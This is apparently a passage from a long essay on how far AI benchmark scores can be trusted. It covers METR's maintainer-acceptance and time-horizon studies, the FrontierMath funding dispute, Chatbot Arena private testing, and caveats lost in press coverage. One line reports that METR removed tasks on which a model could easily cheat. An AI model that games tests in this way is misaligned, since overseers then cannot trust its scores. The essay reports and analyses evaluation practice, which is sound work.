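Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose one model solves 60% of 500 problems and another solves 63%. Those scores are enough to show that the second model solved more of these 500, at least in that run, but not that it would also solve more of the next 500. The standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, and the standard error of the difference, treating the scores as independent, is about 3.1, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck. Comparing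 the models problem by problem usually gives a more precise answer, because both face the same hard problems.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some of the best known, and that one reviewer coded most of the articles. Two people coded a sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Figures such as the share of contested definitions are therefore rather uncertain. The 16% for error estimates is probably more reliable, because it is easier to see whether an article includes them. Neither figure shows that the benchmarks give wrong answers, since a test can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

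### Would the maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to accept. Their decision is much closer to real use than an automatic score, and METR has compared the two twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) was a small study prompted by two results that seemed to conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could finish about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's tests, but experienced developers in a randomized trial had worked more slowly when they used AI. METR gave the model 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points) passed the tests written by the human developers. Staff then read 15 of the patches and found none ready to use. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours.

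None of those four patches included adequate tests, and three lacked proper documentation. Both projects are large and strict about tests and documentation, but a small company might have accepted the code as it was. METR's own staff judged the patches, knowing that a model had written them. METR excluded several other runs in which the model had found the human solution online.

The second study fixed several of these weaknesses. METR paid four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. It also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, to see how consistent the maintainers were.

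Each model tried 95 problems, for 475 attempts in all, and 265 of the patches (56%) passed the automatic tests. Maintainers would have accepted about 21% of all attempts, which is 35 points lower. Comparing those figures directly would be unfair to the models, because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had been accepted before. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives 31%, which leaves a gap of about 25 points. METR reports an average gap of 24.2 points.

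Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some had untidy code, but others had faults the tests should have caught, such as breaking something elsewhere or failing to solve the original problem.

The 68% baseline is the least certain number in the calculation because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would shrink to about 18 points at 55% and grow to about 30 at 81%, so it exists across the whole range. METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid solutions by showing maintainers some patches that had failed, and found that this had happened on only one of 27 problems.

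METR's study undermines the reading of "60% on SWE-bench Verified" as "60% of problems solved". METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also far behind the models of late 2026. The study provides weaker evidence on whether the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers is growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the scores, but the difference fell to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release.

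### Level on the index, far apart at work

In November 2026, the strongest public models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. But when Hong hand-graded their output on Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the employee standard on average, and Fable 5.2 met 82%.

GPT-6 Astra had also scored 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model did no better on these tasks, even though it scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam.

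The index could miss such a difference because of the kind of task it contains. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. In the October round the models were better at well-defined tasks like data analysis than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In November two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so using a model as a grader to save money is risky.

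Using Epoch's percentages to make claims about real use also requires a similarity judgement. A model that scores 82% may have done less than 82% of the job, because the remaining items may be the hard ones. The scores also rest on few tasks. With only 11, as in October, scoring zero instead of full marks on one task would lower a model's average by about 9 points, so two tasks could account for the whole gap between Fable and Astra.

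GDPx, another test of professional work, puts the two models in the opposite order. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on its 206 tasks from 11 fields, though they call it bad at software engineering. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. Epoch's test covers making charts and planning research, while GDPx includes chip design and quantitative trading. A company choosing between the two models would do better to try them on its own work than to add up the published scores.

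### What rankings can support

Defenders of benchmarks make the strong counterargument that models usually keep the same ranking from one setting to another, even if their scores don't carry over.

The best evidence comes from image recognition. For years researchers compared their systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing systems on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems that did best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones, with few exceptions. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt went further and built a collection of similar size with quite different contents. When they trained the main ImageNet systems on it from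 scratch, the systems ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

The likely reason is that many differences between a test and real use affect all the competitors alike. Harder photographs, for example, lower every competitor's score. Similarly, a missile design that scatters less than its rival over the Pacific will probably scatter less over the Arctic, even if a poor gravity map sends both off target.

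On Epoch's index, for example, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart were reporting 169 and 166 for the same models, with Astra still ahead.

Language models are a harder case, because their makers prepare them for different things. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that benchmarks often disagree about which model is better, even when they are meant to test similar skills. The rankings agreed much more when every model received the same training for a benchmark before taking it. This suggests that some models are generally stronger learners. But customers use a model with whatever preparation its maker gave it, so for them the disagreement remains.

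The reply therefore supports claims that one model is better than another when the gap between them is large. This year's leading models are better than last year's, and a buyer can safely prefer one that is far ahead on several relevant benchmarks. METR's data partly support this. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also done much worse on the tests. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but acceptance hardly changed, although more of the rejected patches were rejected only for untidy code.

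Rankings cannot settle a near tie, such as the one between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They also cannot show that a model is good enough for a given task, since even the top model may fall short and a customer may need only the tenth. An employer deciding whether to give a model a job needs to know how capable it is in absolute terms, as does anyone asking whether a model is too weak to cause serious harm.

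## Who runs the tests and which results are published

Engineers can learn a lot from a test that their system fails, but a failure in front of customers or politicians can cost a programme its funding. Many tests have to both inform engineers and persuade funders, which gives the people who run them a reason to make them easy.

### Missile tests that had to succeed

*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes the flight tests of an American system for shooting down long-range missiles. The interceptor carries no explosive and destroys a warhead by flying into it in space. Each test cost around $100 million. Engineers needed the tests to find faults, but Congress and the public watched them to decide whether the system worked, so Spinardi calls them "public experiments", a term from Harry Collins.

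An attacker would probably release decoys along with the warhead, so the interceptor has to pick out the right object. On two early flights, in 1997 and 1998, it only flew past and observed a warhead among balloons of several sizes and decoys shaped like warheads. The first attempts to hit the warhead used fewer decoys, and they looked quite different from the target. Critics concluded that the interceptor could not tell a good decoy from a warhead. General Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, replied that making tests complicated too early would make it hard to find the cause of a failure. He also said that a programme without occasional failures was not testing hard enough.

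This tolerance of failure did not last. In December 2002, days after a failed test, President George W. Bush ordered the military to have the system in service by 2004. Two more tests failed, in December 2004 and February 2005, because the interceptor did not launch. A review panel then told the agency to put successful missions first, partly because they might discourage other countries from investing in missiles. The next hit came in September 2006, on a flight the agency had advertised as a test of sensors. Spinardi attributes that description to fear of criticism or a lack of confidence in the technology. As of 2008, no interception attempt since 2002 had included decoys, and no attempt had ever taken place at night, although sunlight changes how a warhead looks to a heat sensor.

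Bush's officials had defended early deployment as a way of learning by doing. Spinardi argues that it had the opposite effect, because failures became too embarrassing to risk. A more innocent explanation is that the engineers had just had three equipment failures and sensibly went back to basics. The 2006 flight was also harder in some ways, because it used a new flight path and one of the system's own radars. But a year later the agency repeated essentially the same test instead of adding decoys. Even some supporters of missile defence complained that the tests were too easy.

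The history suggests asking, for any test, whether the testers would have published a failure and whether they make the test harder after a success.

### What launch tables are for

By this standard, the table of benchmark scores that a company publishes with a new model is mainly for persuasion. The company chooses the benchmarks, the settings and the publication date. Live demonstrations are riskier than recorded ones. Grill recalls that Google's market value fell by about $100 billion in one day after its Bard chatbot made an error in a product showcase. A loss of that size is a strong reason to record demonstrations in advance. Google later recorded one for its Gemini model, and critics said the video was misleading about how fast the model responded.

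Engineers at the laboratories also run the same benchmarks on unfinished models to see which changes help. The laboratories publish some of what they learn on the model's launch page. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on recent software flaws, though it did not have to.

Some of OpenAI's later changes to the Astra table were large, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that tier has 43 problems, two of them public. Fable's three scores match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of the other 41. Astra stayed at 97.6%, or 40 out of 41, so its lead over Fable went from four problems to eight and then to six. Astra's reported rate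 of hallucinations, or made-up statements, fell from 4.2% to 2% and then went back up.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users would get. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised, because settings often change in the days before a launch, but he wanted companies to state what they had changed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford said that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained on a health benchmark. This is more consistent with hurried checking than with a plan to mislead.

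### Who decides what counts as a capability?

When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it sorted the results under headings such as "reasoning", "math" and "general". The "general" heading contained a single benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, on which Gemini scored 90% and OpenAI's model 86.4%. Someone had chosen to treat this kind of exam as a measure of general ability. Grill calls capabilities "contested constructions" because people arrive at them through many such choices, which others can dispute but the companies largely control.

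One of Grill's examples is the claim that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Later researchers found that the apparent jumps depended on how people scored the tests. For example, a model might get credit for a ten-step task only if every step is right. If its chance of getting each step right rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its score on the whole task leaps from about 11% to 60%, and both descriptions of its progress are accurate.

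If control over testing distorts the scores themselves, companies should report higher scores than outsiders get. Epoch AI compared the two on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for one model from each of eight developers. Six of the seven developers that had reported a score gave a higher one than Epoch measured, but the average difference was only 1.1 points, about the same as its standard error. For any one model, the comparison could miss an exaggeration smaller than roughly four to six points. Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Epoch measured at 55%, a difference Epoch attributes to different test settings.

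This evidence counts against the idea that companies routinely inflate their scores, but it does not address Grill's argument about who picks the tests. Evidence against that argument would be models doing just as well on tests that outsiders chose and ran. ARC Prize's test of Astra comes close, because Astra was far ahead of earlier models even in the foundation's standard setup, where it scored well below its best.

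*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) is a history of why researchers trust benchmark contests. It begins in the early 1960s at Bell Labs, where two researchers had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits. One of the researchers, Highleyman, offered to post the 1,800 characters to anyone who wanted to test a program for reading handwriting. He warned that the collection was incomplete, but people adopted it as a standard. In 1986 the US defence research agency DARPA returned to funding AI after a decade of distrust, on the condition that a neutral government body would score the systems. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations. The winning team combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the result because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

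Orr and Kang conclude that leaderboards can create an illusion of progress. This explains the Netflix case well, and also why launch tables look like league tables. But their first case is evidence in favor of shared tests. Two researchers had reported that their program recognized 78.4% of handwritten characters, but the same method recognized only 19.6% of those in the Bell Labs collection. The new handwriting may have been harder, but without shared data no outsider could have challenged the claim. The best systems on ImageNet also did best on new photographs, which we would not expect if contests produced mostly illusions.

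### FrontierMath and the two o3 scores

FrontierMath shows how people can lose trust in a benchmark even if its scores are honest. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a set of hard, unpublished problems written by mathematicians, and the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI said that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%.

That same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Fortune (2025) called it "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on the forum, "We made a mistake", and explained that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the o3 launch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*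 disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several commenters objected that OpenAI could still benefit by testing experimental models on the problems and keeping the designs that scored best. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

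Epoch published that test on April 18, 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the o3 OpenAI had just released scored about 10%. This result does not prove that OpenAI cheated in December. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's Mark Chen had said at the announcement that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which gave the model far more computing power for each problem. Candid.Technology reported that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou later said the company had made the released model cheaper and more useful in general. The two tests also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI's and 290 for Epoch's. Glazer pointed out that the announcement had included two scores, one of at least 25% and one no higher than 10%. The lower score matched what customers got, and the higher one was probably accurate for a setup that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

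Epoch can check whether OpenAI's access helps its models by comparing their scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on those Epoch keeps back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI has solutions to and 42% of those kept back. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead, although only OpenAI has access to its part of the benchmark. These results do not show what happened with o3, but they make it unlikely that high scores depend on having seen the solutions.

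Epoch AI now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they begin, and its FrontierMath pages list OpenAI as the funder. When the AI company xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 in 2025, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it publishes all results regardless of performance.

Errors in the problems turned out to affect the scores more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. All the scores rose, as Mantell and Stewart reported, while the rankings stayed similar. The errors had been lowering scores during the year and a half in which people argued about whether the benchmark made models look too good.

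Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, so that tier can no longer show much further progress. Epoch has moved on to unsolved problems, which have no known solutions that could leak. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists one new benchmark, announced in September 2026, that consists of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. Epoch had the problems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

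### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a question, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. This puzzled users who preferred models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis of 2 million votes on 243 models, found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested as many as 27 versions in one month before the Llama 4 launch, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular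 Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

Meta denied artificially boosting its Llama 4 scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" benchmark results. But the reported score for Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond, 69.8%, was close to the 67% that Epoch measured.

The Arena team said it publishes a score only for the version a company releases, and disputed that testing many versions automatically brings an advantage. The size of any advantage depends on how noisy the scores are. If a company enters 20 identical copies of a model, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. The critics had simulated a gain of 100 points from 20 entries, which requires a standard error of more than 50 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal apparently by the Arena team, reports a gain about a tenth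 as large in a simulation with 50 identical entries. A rough calculation supports the rebuttal. After 2,000 votes against equally good opponents, the standard error is about 8 points, so the best of 20 copies would gain about 15.

However, real versions differ. A company that tries 27 styles and releases the one voters like best will have a model that keeps winning votes but isn't necessarily better at anything else. Willison, a software developer, complained that the Arena's first reply ignored this problem. If companies can enter dozens of versions and hide the low scores, they have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public loses information about how good their models usually are.

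The critics have interests too. Cohere, which presents the study on its website, makes language models that compete with those of the companies criticized in the study. That is a reason to check the study's numbers, as the Arena team did with the simulation.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, also promised new rules in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It would state openly that every company may test several versions, and it would mark the models it had retired. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its score would be "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes. New votes can correct a score inflated by luck, but not one inflated by a style chosen to please voters. The site is now called Arena, and the reply is still online there.

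### Results that outsiders cannot check

Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run, so it has none for models that companies use only internally. It could correct the impression left by the first o3 score because OpenAI eventually released the model. ARC Prize also found that the released o3 did much worse on its reasoning tests than the December 2024 version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

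People can sometimes check what a model produced without having access to the model. For example, a mathematician or a computer can check a proof without any information about how it was found. This does not work when publishing the result would do harm.

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping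 to develop new attacks.

The case for secrecy is strong. Criminals could use a published attack at once, while banks and governments may need years to replace an encryption method. Anyone who has stored intercepted messages could also read them, even after the encryption was replaced. But secrecy means the public has to take the companies' word that the weaknesses are real and that they are not urgent. Both claims suit the companies, because the first makes their models look powerful and the second reassures people. The NSA is not a neutral judge either, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them.

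*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Such discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so keeping them secret may only delay their spread.

An earlier case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge secret cryptographic work. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard with advice from the NSA. Neither would fully explain part of the design, and critics suspected it hid a weakness. Around 1990 two academics published a powerful new method of attack, and the standard resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's Don Coppersmith then revealed that the designers had known about the method in 1974, strengthened the cipher against it and kept quiet for security reasons. The critics had been wrong about that part of the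 design but right that the key was too short.

Companies can let others check some secret findings without publishing them. An outside cryptographer could encrypt a message and challenge the company to read it. If the company succeeded, it would show that its attack works without revealing how. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of its paper now to prove later what it had written and when. The challenge works only if the attack is practical. Many attacks just shorten the time needed to break a cipher from one impossibly long period to another, and someone outside the company has to read the argument to confirm them.

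## How caveats are lost as a result is repeated

Most people hear of a result second-hand, from a headline, a slide or a speech, even when evaluators publish their methods in full. Whoever passes it on has to shorten it, and usually leaves out some caveats, such as the error range, the type of task or the test setting.

### From conjecture to common knowledge

In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar described scientists dropping qualifications from statements about the hormone TRF. They also drew up a scale for this process, which sorts statements into five types by how much doubt or explanation comes with them. The table applies the scale to a test of an AI model, with made-up examples.

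| Type of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Conjecture | AI models may soon finish programming jobs that take a person hours. |
| 2. Claim that comes with the state of the evidence | In our tests the model finished about half of the two-hour programming tasks, but we had few tasks of that length. |
| 3. Claim credited to a source | A research group found that the model can finish two-hour programming tasks. |
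| 4. Plain statement of fact | The model can do two-hour tasks. |
| 5. Assumption too obvious to state | A manager gives the model a two-hour task without wondering whether it can do it. |

A statement moves down the table when later writers repeat it as plain fact, and back up when they write "the company claims that". Its position shows only how people word it, not whether it is true.

Leaving out a caveat can also be sensible. Cookery books say that water boils at 100°C and don't mention air pressure, which only matters to people cooking high in the mountains.

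### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has moved most of the way down this table in less than two years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because benchmark scores are hard to relate to real work. A time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. METR predicts that a model with a 50% horizon of two hours will succeed in half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

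METR pays specialists, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do the tasks against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

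T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. Models fail less often on shorter tasks, so a higher success rate requires shorter tasks. In the paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons.

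Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, is one of the last models that METR could measure reasonably well with its original kind of task. In a note that March, METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and other figures in the note imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The first is about ten times the second, so β is about 0.6. The formula then gives Opus 4.6 an 82% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, 66% for four hours and 40% for 24 hours.

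*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a very wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by resampling its tasks at random many times and refitting the curve, so they mainly show how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set. None of the set's about 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval comes from extending the curve past the longest task.

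Failures on easy tasks also raised Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. It occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, which flattened the curve. A flatter curve falls more slowly for long tasks, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all those short tasks, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

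### From the paper to the headlines

Kwa and colleagues' boldest prediction was that, "if these results generalize to real-world software tasks", within five years AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR's announcement for general readers, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), added that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact". But neither its title nor the title of the paper's first version mentioned software. METR has since added that caveat to the paper's title, which now refers to "Long Software Tasks".

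*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that many people misread METR's time horizons paper as predicting that AI would be able to do anything a person can do remotely in a month. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors listed such misreadings in a METR note (2026). "Time horizon" sounds like the length of time a model can work alone, but models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. Horizons also differ between fields. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for physically making coffee is about two minutes.

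Even "50%" is easy to misread. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who learns which tasks fall into which group can therefore do much better than 50%.

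Specialists drop caveats too. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises a model's time horizon as the "longest task that the model can complete" and omits the success rate. Opus 4.6 would fail half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and it completes some longer ones.

Journalists went further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says the graph is about software development, but then describes AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. A model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good, even at programming.

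In November METR published an update, and Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The headline calls this a week's worth of work, which METR distinguishes from a week-long task. Forty separate one-hour problems add up to a week's worth of work, but METR counts them as one-hour tasks, however many a model solves. The same headline does add that AI "still fails the judgment test".

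Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both say that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. Kwa and colleagues had reported a doubling time of seven months, with a possible speed-up since 2024. Both accounts present the newer, faster rate as the original finding. Newsroom America's story also mentions that people often misinterpreted the plot.

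Forecasters have reasons to keep the caveats, because events will show whether they were right, but they differ in how far they go beyond the data. A forum post, also called *METR Time Horizons*, carefully says that models are improving about tenfold a year "on METR's Time Horizon benchmark", and expects the pace to slow. It still treats the current rate as a sign that AGI may be about three years away, which a set of software tasks cannot establish. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called the measure the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. METR's January note points out that the project's forecast depends heavily on one assumption about how the growth will accelerate. Changing that assumption can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

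Cotra, who now works at METR, kept the caveats on a result and still learned from it. In January Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra wrote, "I don't take the specific number literally", but concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, is also careful. It states that a horizon "is not the time an agent can work unattended", leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and describes its own dates as an extrapolation.

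According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the chart also helped set off the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Caveats are more likely to survive in official documents when the evaluators write the text themselves. METR (2026) drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final wording. The summary includes the phrase "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" about whether the model can fully automate AI research.

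Research on health news also suggests that hype often starts close to the original research. In a 2014 study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers behind them and the resulting news stories. About 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did. When a release exaggerated its advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. This is a correlation, and some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But the result fits Brown and Michael's finding that scientists themselves made bold promises about pig organs.

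### What critics found and METR changed

Some of the best criticism concerns the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. If so, "exponential" describes the length of the tasks, and we can't say whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

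The time a task takes humans can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. In another set of software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success. According to METR's January note, the reason is still unclear.

The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. In its March note, METR calculates that four out of five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for the noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this.

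METR leaves failed human attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting them would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This supports METR's main defence, that its paper set out to measure the growth rate and did not depend on any one model's exact horizon. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the growth rate too.

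METR had already tried several other curves in March. Most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizons. The version that used the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it gives Opus 4.6 a little over 8 hours instead of 12. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version beats METR's usual method, then improved on it with their own. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowers the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. That could reflect contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a few tasks have too much influence.

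In January 2026, METR also enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). It changed or removed some old tasks because their instructions were confusing, a model could easily cheat on them, or the scoring was wrong. The new estimates mostly fell within the old error ranges, but METR recalculated them for only 14 of the 33 models. In March it fixed a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the horizons of recent models up to 20% too long.

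By then the tasks were becoming too easy for the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model can do. So the 228-task set no longer measures the strongest models, except to show that most of its tasks are too easy for them.

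The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a full title that ends "and are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so it can again give a figure for models like Astra. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. If "a working week" means 40 hours, Astra is already at the top of the range that Cotra thought likely for the end of the year. However, human times for tasks this long are mostly estimates, so the exact figure is less reliable than the earlier ones.

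### "The most important charts in AI are wrong"

People also drop caveats from findings that make AI look weak. The day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a critique that compares the chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how well AI does in their own research. Naam estimates that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

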